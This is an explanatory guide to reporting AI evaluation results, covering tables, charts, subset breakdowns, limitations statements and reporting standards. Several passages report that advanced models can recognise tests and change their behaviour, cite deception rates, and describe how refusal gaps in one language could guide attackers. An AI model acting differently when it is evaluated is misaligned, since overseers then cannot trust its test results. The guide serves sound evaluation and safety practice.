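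Item response theory can help find models whose totals hide unusual failures. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) detects changes in behaviour with person-fit statistics, which flag a model whose pattern of right and wrong answers is unlikely given its estimated ability. A model that handles hard safety questions well but fails several easy ones would stand out, although its total might look normal. This check cannot find failures on questions that were never asked, so evaluators still need enough items on each serious risk. They should report the number of failures and items for those subsets whatever the subscore test indicates, for the same reason that a report may include the worst subset score beside the average.

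## Tables and charts that give each result once

Once evaluators have chosen which subset scores to report, they have to decide where each one goes. The same score can easily end up in a table, a bar chart, the paragraph below the chart and the summary at the front. Readers who see it again have to work out whether it is a new result. The copies can also become inconsistent if someone corrects one and forgets the others.

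### One place for each number

Medical journals have a rule against such repetition. In *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks authors not to repeat all the data from tables and figures in the text, and not to show the same data in both a graph and a table. The text should cover only the most important observations. Applied to an evaluation report, this means that every number has one place, which depends on what readers will do with it:

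| What the reader wants | Place | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| An exact value | Table | Model B's score in Swahili |
| A pattern across many values | Chart | How scores in 40 languages rise with the amount of training text |
| The meaning for a decision | Text | Model B is the better choice if more than one question in seven is in Swahili |
| Material for checking or new analyses | Appendix or data file | Every answer from each model, with its score |

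*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides its results in much the same way. The benchmark tests AI systems that research a question and write an expert report on it. One table gives exact scores for 16 systems on seven qualities, and heat maps (grids of coloured cells) show finer breakdowns by 25 aspects of quality and 13 subject areas. The text points out what a reader might miss in the table, such as the mixed effect of web search. Search raised the average of Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.67 to 6.41 out of 10, but its scores fell on all five qualities that do not concern outside sources.

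The summary is an exception to this rule. The main results have to appear in both the abstract and the body because, as ICMJE points out, many readers see only the abstract. ICMJE also warns that the two often differ. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), describes a system for bringing published evaluation results into a common format. Its abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the body gives 101,955 and 12. The difference is harmless here, but readers cannot tell which figures are current. Evaluators can prevent such errors by having software insert each number from a single data file wherever it appears.

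### Building a table

The invented benchmark with 900 English and 100 Swahili items gave model A a headline score of 76.0% and model B one of 74.5%. Evaluators can turn these two numbers into a useful table in six steps:

1. Give each subset a row and each model a column.
2. Add the number of items in each subset. ICMJE asks for the absolute numbers behind percentages, and readers can work them out from this column (80% of 900 items is 720 correct answers).
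3. Add a 95% confidence interval to each score, calculated from its standard error.
4. Add a total row whose label states the weights.
5. Add a column for the difference between the models, with its own interval.
6. Write a title and a note that let someone understand the table without the text. The note should name the model versions, the scoring rule and the number of tries per item, and explain the "±" sign.

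The result might look like this, with the title "Accuracy of models A and B by language" and a note that "±" marks a 95% confidence interval and that each model tried each item once:

| Language | Items | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | B minus A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 80 ± 2.6 | 75 ± 2.8 | −5 ± 3.9 |
| Swahili | 100 | 40 ± 9.6 | 70 ± 9.0 | +30 ± 13.1 |
| All items (English 90%, Swahili 10%) | 1,000 | 76.0 ± 2.5 | 74.5 ± 2.7 | −1.5 ± 3.7 |

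The last column keeps to the one-place rule because, although anyone can subtract 80 from 75, readers cannot work out its intervals by looking at the other columns. In English, model A's interval runs from 77.4% to 82.6% and model B's from 72.2% to 77.8%. Many readers would take this overlap to mean that the models might be equally good, but the interval for the difference runs from −8.9 to −1.1, which excludes zero. The intervals in this column are calculated as if the models' answers were unrelated, so a question-by-question comparison would usually narrow them.

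The note about "±" matters because authors use the sign for different things. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) reports one model's score on a 1,172-question science test as 71.0% ± 1.3. By the usual formula, 1.3 points is one standard error, so the 95% interval is about twice as wide. A reader who mistook ± 1.3 for the 95% interval could wrongly judge a difference between scores to be significant.

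The same study is a good model for labeling a total row. One of its benchmarks, BFCL, tests whether models use software tools correctly. Sassella and colleagues list BFCL's four groups of tasks, with 1,150, 1,351, 800 and 1,122 items, and state that the overall score is an unweighted average of the groups. Readers can therefore see that the 800 items with several rounds of conversation count for 25% of the total, although they are only 18% of the items.

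The rows should also cover every item. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, tested nine models on 1,000 tasks from the teaching of English as a second language, such as planning lessons and giving feedback. One table breaks the scores down by the resources available to the class:

| Model | Low | Mixed | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.7% | 88.1% | 86.6% | 85.5% |
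| GPT 5.4 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.9% | 56.3% | 58.1% | 65.8% |

The totals, which come from a separate table in the paper, are below all three subset scores for the first two models and above all three for the last. This is impossible if the three subsets contain all the tasks. The breakdown presumably leaves out tasks that do not mention resources, and Qwen3 32B must have done much better on those than on the rest. A "not stated" column and the number of tasks in each group would have made this clear. The task counts would also help readers judge whether GPT 5.4's 1.2-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on low-resource tasks is larger than chance would produce.

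### When a chart replaces the table

The dot plot that matches the table of models A and B has a scale from 0 to 100% along the bottom and a line for each language, with one dot per model. A bar through each dot shows the interval. On the English line, model A's dot is slightly to the right of model B's. On the Swahili line, model B's dot is far to the right of model A's, and both bars are more than three times as long as the English ones.

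With only two languages, the chart adds nothing to the table, so the evaluators should publish the table alone. With 40 languages, the table would have 80 scores and 80 intervals, and few people would notice that, say, model A is weak in every language with little training text. The chart should then replace the table in the main text, with the exact values in a data file. ICMJE likewise recommends graphs as an alternative to tables with many entries. Sorting the languages in the chart by the amount of training text would reveal the weakness, while alphabetical order would probably hide it.

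### What readers can judge from a chart

Charts differ in how accurately people can read them. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked the visual judgements that charts require, from the most to the least accurate:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along identical scales that are not aligned
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

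They based this order partly on earlier research and then tested some of it. In one experiment, they analysed the answers of 51 people who looked at bar charts with two marked bars or segments and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. When both marked parts started from the same baseline, people could compare the positions of their ends, and the typical error was about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. When they were segments higher up in stacked bars, people had to compare lengths, and the typical error was about 5 to 6.5 points. In a second experiment, errors were about twice as large with pie charts, which require people to judge angles, as with ordinary bar charts.

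*An experiment in graphical perception*, a follow-up, again found that people judged position most accurately, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. The distance between the two objects being compared also affected accuracy. In 2010, Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock repeated the 1984 experiment with paid online participants and obtained similar results. Koop (2022) quotes their study in university lecture slides as evidence for such rankings.

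The experiments tested estimates of single ratios, and Cleveland and McGill only assumed that charts allowing more accurate estimates also make patterns easier to see. They conceded that a table is better if exact numbers are the only goal. But the estimation errors are small compared with the uncertainty of most subset scores. For example, model A's Swahili score is 57% of model B's. A reader who misjudged this as 60% would put model A at 42% instead of 40%, which is well within its interval.

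Applied to four common charts for breakdowns, the ranking suggests the following:

| Chart | What readers judge | Space for intervals | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot plot | Position on a common scale | Yes | A few models on up to several dozen subsets |
| Grouped bars | Position on a common scale, less accurately for bars far apart | Yes, but soon crowded | A few models on a few subsets |
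| Heat map | Colour or shading | Only as printed numbers | Finding weak spots among many models and subsets |
| Radar chart | Position on scales that point in different directions, and area | Hardly any | Rarely the best choice |

Grouped bars are nearly as easy to read as dots if the bars being compared are side by side. To help readers compare models, evaluators should therefore group the bars by subset, not by model. Bars also need an axis that starts at zero, because readers see their length as well as where they end. If the axis started at 70%, model A's bar for its total score of 76.0% would be a third taller than model B's for 74.5%, although the score is only 2% higher. A dot plot can start at 70% with less risk, since dots have no length.

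Readers have trouble judging values from shading, so a heat map should have the number printed in each cell. Han and colleagues print the mean and standard deviation for each system and subject area. They note higher scores in AI, engineering and psychology than in history and physics. But DEER has only 50 tasks in 13 areas, or about four per area, and a cell based on four tasks looks as reliable as one based on 400. Evaluators can put the number of items beside each row or column name.

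A radar chart plots a model's score on each subset along a separate axis from the centre and joins the points to form a polygon. Cleveland and McGill did not test radar charts, but the geometry is a reason for caution. The polygon's area depends on the order of the axes. If a model scores 90% on three subsets and 30% on three others, the polygon is 44% larger when the high scores are next to each other than when high and low scores alternate. The area also exaggerates differences, because doubling every score quadruples the area.

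### The charts at the launch of GPT-5

A bar with a printed value gives the same result twice, as its height and as its label. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) lists several cases from OpenAI's August 2025 livestream in which the height and label did not match. In one benchmark chart, the bars labeled 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and the bar labeled 52.8% was taller than both. In a chart about deception, the bar labeled 50.0 was shorter than the bar labeled 47.4.

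Viewers could see that the bars and labels in the GPT-5 launch video didn't match, but not which to believe. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, OpenAI later corrected the height of the bar in the benchmark chart and the number in the deception chart. GPT-5's rate of deception in coding tasks was 16.5%, which fits the bar in the video. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed staff tired from working late.

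Using software that draws the bars and prints their labels from the same data file would prevent mismatches between the two, but it wouldn't catch a wrong number in the file. A quick way to check any bar chart is to see whether ranking the bars by label gives the same order as ranking them by height.

### A breakdown in one sentence

Some breakdowns need neither a table nor a chart. A sentence is enough when one statement is true of nearly all the scores and readers have little reason to look up any one of them. Edgell and colleagues provide an example. Besides the full benchmark, they scored the nine models on a hard subset of 267 tasks, on each of which the top three models had all scored below 80%. They write that scores fell by roughly 12 to 15 points and that the ranking stayed the same. Their own table gives a range from 10.6 points for Magistral Small to 13.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so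 here too a repeated figure differs from the original. A corrected sentence could replace that column of the table:

> On the 267 tasks where the top three models all scored below 80%, every model scored 10.6 to 13.5 points lower than on the full benchmark, and the ranking did not change.

The sentence has to include how the researchers chose the tasks, because their choice guaranteed that the top three models' scores would fall. The other six models' results are more informative, because their scores played no part in the choice.

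A single exception also fits in a sentence. When the ranking penalises long answers, GPT 5.4 drops from second to fourth place, and the other eight models keep their order. The breakdown by skill is too detailed for a sentence, and Edgell and colleagues show the results for all 12 skills in a chart. Someone choosing a model for conversation practice needs the scores for that skill, because GPT 5.4 did worse as a conversation partner for learners than Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5, all of which rank below it overall.

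### Several views of the same records

A printed report has one layout for everyone, but online, evaluators can store each score once and use software to present it in different ways, as Reuel and colleagues do with Evaluation Cards.

Leaderboards usually record a model, a benchmark name and a score. A record such as "GPT-5, MATH, 0.994" does not identify the version of MATH, the part of it or the scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues therefore give every score a path with up to five levels:

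| Level | Meaning | Path of GPT-5's 0.994 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | A dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Readers can start from a claim about a whole family and follow the path down to its evidence. A warning, such as one about missing settings, applies to one model's result on one path, not to every result under the benchmark's name.

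The path works like a tree, but subsets overlap, so a breakdown by language and topic together would need its own set of splits. The paths also depend on software that recognises different spellings of the same name. When Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each type, the software had handled 98.3% of the model names correctly, but only 86.7% of the metric names and 77.4% of the benchmark names. An error can merge two different tests or split one test in two.

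The same records feed two views. The summary view, which readers see first, is for regulators and other non-specialists, and the research view is for people who run or study evaluations:

| Information | Research view | Summary view |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | A list of the missing fields, such as temperature | "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." |
| Different scores for the same test | The size of the difference and the settings that differ | A caution in plain language |
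| Scoring | Type of metric, lowest and highest possible score, details of any judge model | "Higher scores rank higher" |

The summary view also states what each benchmark measures, whom it is for and its main caveat. Reuel and colleagues designed the views after interviewing technical and policy specialists. The policy specialists wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. Participants mostly liked the tool, but the team had recruited them through its own contacts and has not yet systematically tested how well it works for readers. Someone also has to choose the main caveat, and readers who never open the research view will see only that one.

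### What has to stay in the main text

Evaluators who split results between a main text and an appendix can put a bad result where few people will find it. In an invented example, a company tests its assistant in 30 languages. The main text reports "strong results across languages, with an average of 84%", and a table on page 61 of the appendix gives 41% for Amharic. The report contains no false numbers and leaves nothing out. It also meets the guidelines of the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), which tell authors not to omit "inconvenient" data and to report negative results in full, but do not specify where in the report these should appear.

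Splitting results between the main text and an appendix can also produce copies that disagree. In the main text of the L2-Bench paper, the agreement between the chosen judge model and human raters is 0.746, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the appendix, it is 0.719, and 0.746 is the figure for a judge that the team did not choose. The two figures for the chosen judge may come from different samples of ratings, but a reader of the main text alone would not know about the discrepancy.

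A workable rule is that a result belongs in the main text if it could change what a reader does with the system. For most evaluation reports, this would cover:

- Every subset that the evaluators named in advance because of the system's uses or risks, whether the result is good or bad.
- Any subset on which a different model leads, like Swahili in the table above.
- Any subset that clearly falls short of a required standard, with the number of failures and items.
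- One sentence on the remaining subsets, stating how many there are, which has the lowest score and where to find the rest.

Under this rule, the railway's inconclusive result on step-free access stays in the main text. The calculations behind a significance test can go in an appendix, as in the report by Sassella and colleagues, since most readers need only the outcome.

Edgell and colleagues follow the spirit of the rule when they report harmful answers. L2-Bench deducts points for faults such as cultural insensitivity, but these deductions are rare and barely affect the total. The researchers acknowledge that the headline score under-represents these faults, and a separate chart in the main text shows how often each model committed them.

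Naming the lowest of many scores, the fourth item on the list, may needlessly alarm readers because that score is partly due to chance. The report should therefore give its interval and label it as exploratory. A developer that follows the rule may also look worse than a competitor that keeps its weak results in an appendix. Deciding on the layout before the scores are in reduces the temptation to move a result after seeing it.

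## Stating limitations and open challenges

A report can put every important score in the main text and still mislead readers, because scores do not show what the evaluators left out. Readers could not tell from a table of results by language and topic that the railway's evaluators never tried photographs of tickets. Evaluators have to state such gaps in words, and it helps readers to know which ones more work could close. A limitation is a known restriction on what this evaluation's results can show, and more work could usually remove it. An open challenge is a measurement problem that no available method solves in any evaluation.

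### What more work could fix

The railway's evaluation might have two limitations common when evaluating generative systems. The evaluators had a judge model mark the clarity of every reply but never compared its marks with human ones. They also tested European Portuguese but not Brazilian Portuguese, although Brazilian tourists will use the assistant. They know how to fix both and would need only time and money.

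No amount of either would fully solve the problem of models that recognise tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on a meeting of more than 100 researchers, officials and others, reports that some advanced models can notice an evaluation and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked on being tested, and concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. More questions of the same kind would not have helped, because the model could have recognised those too. The Singapore document lists possible remedies, such as removing the cues that give a test away, but does not claim that any of them solves the problem.

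Predicting real-world performance from test results is another open challenge. The Singapore document notes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they do reliably in practice. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that scores reflect both the ability being tested and artefacts of the test setting. An agent may excel on a test without having the underlying ability, or fail for an incidental reason on a task it could do. Because the error can go in either direction, evaluators can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. The paper recommends also giving agents long, open-ended projects, which provide evidence that benchmarks miss but don't show how to predict real-world performance from a benchmark score.

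Readers can respond to a limitation by asking for the missing test or running it themselves, but for an open challenge they need protection that does not depend on the test, such as having staff approve large refunds. Evaluators can also mislead readers by using the wrong label. If the railway company called its missing Brazilian questions an open challenge, it would excuse itself from writing them. If a developer called test recognition a limitation to fix in the next version, it would promise something nobody yet knows how to deliver.

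*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has a classification that can help evaluators choose the label. It separates problems on which experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, problems where a consensus exists but organisations fail to act on it, and conflicts with established risk-management frameworks. A missing comparison between judge and human marks belongs in the second category. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a short list of open problems in an area may only mean that few people have explored it.

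Part of a problem can change from an open challenge to a limitation, or the reverse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, using AUROC, which is another name for the AUC in the chest X-ray study. The researchers found that prompts that bring out this ability in one family of models work less well in another, and that a fixed set of prompts understates the AUROC by up to 0.08. They addressed this limitation by adjusting the prompts to each model. They did not measure whether models tend to think about being tested and act on it, because methods for measuring that are still at an early stage.

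### Weak and strong wordings

A limitations statement for an evaluation should cover at least seven things. The table shows a weak and a strong wording of each for the railway's assistant (all invented):

| What to cover | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and groups not tested | "The assistant may perform differently on other inputs." | "Staff wrote the 400 questions in English and European Portuguese. We did not test Brazilian Portuguese, photographs of tickets or questions from real passengers." |
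| Whether the test measures the ability it names | "No benchmark fully captures customer service." | "The score shows how often the assistant gives the right amount or time in one reply. It does not show whether the assistant asks for missing details or whether passengers understand the answer." |
| Errors of the judge or checking program | "Automatic scoring is imperfect." | "We checked 100 randomly chosen replies by hand. The program had marked four correct replies as wrong and no wrong reply as correct, so the score of 82% is probably 2 to 10 points too low." |
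| Items seen in training | "We cannot rule out contamination." | "We adapted 60 questions from the company's public help pages, which the model may have seen in training. It got 93% of these right and 80% of the other 340." |
| Effort to draw out the ability | "Better prompts might improve the results." | "We spent one day on prompts, tried three of them and gave the model no search tool. A more thorough attempt could raise the score." |
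| Sources of uncertainty left out | "Results may vary." | "The interval of ±3.8 points allows for chance in the choice of questions. It does not allow for updates to the model, which the provider makes without notice." |
| Conclusions the results do not support | "More research is needed before wider use." | "These results do not show that the assistant can advise on step-free access. In a separate set of 12 such questions it got 9 right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 91%." |

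Any of the weak wordings would still be true in a report on a different system, which is a quick way to recognise them. The strong wordings fit only this evaluation, and several also give the likely direction and size of the error in the score. The range of 2 to 10 points, for example, is the Wilson interval for four errors in 100 replies.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model saw test items in training, because the developers of commercial models rarely let them search the training data. The 13-point gap in the table could mean that the model remembered the help pages, or only that those questions were easier. The developer could find out by searching its own data. Evaluators cannot remove this limitation alone, but they can keep some new questions secret and compare the model's scores on those with its scores on the existing ones.

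Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's abilities, can affect results more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, found that results on certain agent tasks varied much more with elicitation than with the version of the model. Apollo Research observed that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with better elicitation. When a model fails a task, an evaluation therefore shows only that it failed under the conditions tested. For this reason, the Singapore document says that evaluation reports should include the elicitation procedure, the system version, the test environment, the task, the success criteria and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk.

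### The ability a benchmark names

A benchmark's name often suggests a broader ability than its questions test. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how well the creators of language-model benchmarks deal with it. The review started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini removed those that were off topic, which left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

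Almost every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from readily available datasets. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

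The source of a benchmark's questions can limit what its score measures in ways that readers would not guess. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles awkward numbers. Another example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose creators called it useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but would want more evidence before treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. They also note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that the original questions were in the training data.

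The review covered only papers from academic conferences, so it missed the benchmarks that companies release without peer review. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also judged mostly what the authors wrote, and a benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued that it was.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the ability they are meant to measure, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models alike. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same ability. Rankings on BBQ accuracy, which Ai2 had linked to general reasoning,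 were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other tests of bias. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

Weak agreement between two benchmarks does not prove that either is invalid, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, because the two may define bias in different but reasonable ways. But an evaluator who relies on BBQ alone should write that the score may partly reflect reasoning, and name the forms of bias that BBQ leaves out. Much of this criticism is already in print for well-known benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gathers about 100 publications on the limitations of benchmarking.

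### Limitations as expected effects

Gehrmann and colleagues propose stating limitations as expected effects, which produces the most specific wording. Their example sentence about COVID-19 news includes a condition (the same source but a new topic), the size of the effect (a drop of 20%), its uncertainty (±5) and the measure (BLEURT, an automatic metric).

A disaggregated result contains all four. The railway's assistant got all 256 timetable questions right and 72 of the 144 refund questions, or 50%. The gap is 50 points, and its 95% confidence interval is about ±8. The report can therefore state:

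> Expect accuracy to be 50±8 points lower on questions about refunds than on questions about timetables, in both English and Portuguese.

Telling readers to "expect accuracy to be 32±10 points lower in Portuguese" would be misleading, because that gap comes from the mix of topics. Even the sentence about refunds predicts a gap without explaining it, because refund questions also require arithmetic. Explaining the gap would take a causal test like those in a model audit.

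Gehrmann and colleagues also did not specify whether they meant a drop of 20% or of 20 percentage points. A system that scores 80% would fall to 64% in the first case and to 60% in the second. Readers also cannot tell from an average how the drop is spread across summaries. A 20% drop could mean that every summary gets slightly worse or that one in five becomes useless. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore added a second sentence giving the share of summaries that non-expert readers could not understand.

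This form works only for conditions that the evaluators have tested. It can't show how a system will perform in an untested language variety, such as Brazilian Portuguese, so a report still needs to state the gaps in testing plainly.

### An accuracy figure left out

Sometimes the most useful limitation to state is that the results do not justify the number readers want. A good example is *CALLIOPE* (Kadir, 2026), which presents a system of the same name for oral exams. The system records a learner's spoken answers, asks follow-up questions and has two AI models score the answers on six qualities, such as accuracy of content and depth of explanation. Kadir, its developer, tested it with a silent recording and three computer-voiced answers to a biology question: one correct, one partial and one full of misconceptions. In the final test, the spoken answers received 100, 62 and 8 points out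 of 100, respectively.

Although the system appeared to rank every answer correctly, Kadir writes that the test cases "do not support an accuracy percentage", because they were deliberately very different and had no independent grades to compare the scores with. The sample was also very small. Even with independent grades, three correct results out of three would give a Wilson interval from 44% to 100%.

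The paper also has a table that lists each claim the tests support beside the evidence a stronger claim would need. The tests showed that both models returned complete scores for the three spoken answers. To claim that those scores are valid, Kadir would need repeated runs, results for different groups of learners, and grades from teachers who had not seen the models' scores.

Kadir reports awkward details too. The answer full of misconceptions received zero for content but 0.6 out of 1 for clarity and 0.4 for awareness of one's own thinking. On some qualities, the two models differed by 0.8. Such candour is easier, though, when the author has no impressive accuracy figure to give up. A company with a score of 95% on a large benchmark would find it harder to explain what that score does not establish.

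### Why researchers leave limitations out

In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) worked with 30 researchers, most of them in machine learning, to find out what stops them from discussing limitations. More than half mentioned a fear that reviewers would reject their papers. One explained that reviewers can reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many. Another had left out limitations with possible harmful effects on society because other papers did not mention such limitations. Some admitted to overstating how widely their findings apply because reviewers value general results.

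Other reasons had less to do with fear. Page limits force authors to choose which limitations to include, and many did not know which mattered most. Junior researchers found it hard to recognise limitations at all, partly because few published papers discuss them. Of the 66 papers that Gehrmann and colleagues checked, only 29% discussed the limits of their method. Most of the participating researchers had volunteered through social media or came from the team's own network, so they were probably more willing than most to discuss limitations.

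One participant objected in principle to speculating about untested risks, and compared it to health warnings that people follow for decades before anyone checks them. The objection applies to sentences such as "the assistant may fail for Brazilian users", but not to statements of fact such as "we did not test Brazilian Portuguese".

Smith and colleagues turned their findings into a worksheet, also called REAL ML. Authors first think about where limitations could come from, such as a lack of time, failed experiments or their own decisions. They then list the limitations and consider, for each one, what they could have done instead and what different readers need to know. Finally, they draft the text. When the team started with a list of common types of limitation, participants fixated on the examples, so evaluators who use a checklist like the seven points above should probably review their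 own decisions first. All four researchers who tried the near-final version on their own felt better prepared, which is encouraging, but four people are too few to establish that the worksheet works.

Conferences have tried to change the incentives. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper. Its guidance (NeurIPS, 2022) encourages a separate limitations section. It asks authors to name their strong assumptions and what would happen if these did not hold, to consider whether they used only a few datasets or runs, and to describe what affects performance, such as poor light for face recognition. The guidance acknowledges that authors may fear reviewers will use their honesty as grounds for rejection, but says it could be worse if reviewers discover a limitation that the paper does not mention. NeurIPS promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise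 honesty.

According to the checklist on its site in April 2026, NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before review. Answering "No" to the question on limitations means that the paper has limitations but does not discuss them. This answer is generally not grounds for rejection, but readers can see it because NeurIPS publishes the checklist with the paper. For papers about evaluation, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. Reviewers also have to check which claims a new dataset supports, under what assumptions and with what limits. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language technology, requires a section on limitations and does not count it towards the page limit.

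Such rules do not guarantee that reviewers follow them, and they do not bind companies, which have more to fear from customers and competitors than from reviewers. A company that publishes its assistant's weak results on refunds may lose a contract to a competitor that never tested refunds. Buyers can reduce this disadvantage by asking every supplier the same questions, so that a supplier no longer looks better for leaving out a result.

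### Standard phrases

A required limitations section can easily become boilerplate. Smith and colleagues cite an account of three ways researchers write about limitations. Some apologize for their faults, some mention a limitation only to play it down, and some consider how a limitation affects their findings. The last approach is the best and the least common.

A randomised trial suggests that standard statements of limitations have little effect on readers. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) took 30 summaries of medical reviews, all favourable to a treatment, and made versions of each with and without a passage on limitations. Three hundred clinicians each read one version of one summary and rated their confidence in the results from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.4 with the passage and 4.6 without it,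 and the confidence interval for the difference, from −0.4 to 0.7, excludes an effect as large as one point.

However, the passages were close to the weak wordings in the table. Each had at most two sentences, began with "This review is limited by" and typically had 27 words. One mentioned small samples and poor methods but did not explain how much these might have changed the estimated benefit of the treatment. The readers were also experienced clinicians who were not very confident even without the passage. The trial is therefore good evidence against short, uniform statements, but it did not test specific ones such as "expect accuracy to be 50 points lower on refunds". Evaluators can also put the most serious limitation next to the score it affects, where readers who skip the limitations section will still see it.

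### Results that could help misuse

Detailed reports can also help people who want to do harm. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with building weapons, but only 70% of those written in one particular language. A breakdown by language would show attackers which one to use. A breakdown of the model's capabilities could be just as useful to them, since it might show which steps of a dangerous process the model handles well. This danger is plausible because several developers have reported that their evaluations no longer rule out a high risk of misuse for biological weapons, according to the Singapore document.

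This justifies limiting who sees certain details, but not dropping the finding. The public report can state that refusals are much less reliable in at least one language, how large the gap is and what the developer has done about it. Vetted researchers and government evaluators can receive the name of the language, the prompts and the replies. NeurIPS has a similar exception to its usual rule that reviewers need open access to datasets. In rare cases, authors may restrict a dataset for ethical or public-interest reasons if an established and efficient process decides who gets it. The developer can also fix the weakness before publishing the details, but this does not work for open-weight models because users may keep running copies they have already downloaded.

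A developer could use security as a pretext for hiding results that are merely embarrassing. The limitations statement should therefore name the kind of result withheld, the reason, and an outside organisation that has seen the full results. A strong statement would read, "We have withheld refusal rates by language for requests about weapons. An independent evaluator has checked the full results and our summary of them." Most breakdowns don't need to be withheld, since a low score on refund questions, for example, would not help an attacker.

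## What reporting standards ask for and what published reports contain

Evaluators mostly decide for themselves how much to publish, but researchers and governments have written a growing number of documents about what an evaluation report should contain. These documents differ most on breakdowns. Several ask for them only indirectly, while the EU's AI Act makes accuracy for particular groups of people part of a legal duty. Audits suggest that published results fall well short of the advice.

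### Guidance for evaluators

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers published between 2018 and 2025 and found complaints that readers of evaluation reports cannot repeat the evaluation, cannot find or understand the results, or cannot hold anyone responsible for them. The paper proposes a short form to accompany each model. The form lists the languages and the types of input and output tested and, for each benchmark, the ability measured, the metric, the score and the style of prompt. It has separate rows for safety results, followed by risk assessments from outside evaluators and footnotes from the developer.

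The list of languages prevents a common confusion, in which readers assume that a model has been tested in every language the developer names in its training data. However, the form has no place for separate scores by language, the number of items, or a confidence interval. Dhar and colleagues wanted developers to be able to fill it in without paying for extra evaluations.

Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues, are a software system rather than a form. The team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations and arranged them by stage, from an evaluation's design to its publication. Few people had used earlier forms and checklists, which required extra work, so the software collects what others have already published. It fills in up to 28 fields for each benchmark and shows readers which ones remain empty, but it does not assign grades. Each score has a path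 that can include the part of the benchmark it comes from, so the system can record a breakdown wherever someone has published one.

STREAM, a 2025 standard developed with advice from 23 experts, is narrower, covering only reports on tests for dangerous abilities, starting with chemistry and biology. It asks developers to disclose what each test covers, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. It doesn't address how well a model serves different groups of users, so a company could follow it closely and publish nothing on that subject.

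In the United States, NIST published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and is meant for technical staff who test language models and agents with automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several of the draft's recommendations on reporting. The draft recommends that evaluators quantify the uncertainty of their scores, accounting for both the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. It also recommends that they qualify their claims and "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

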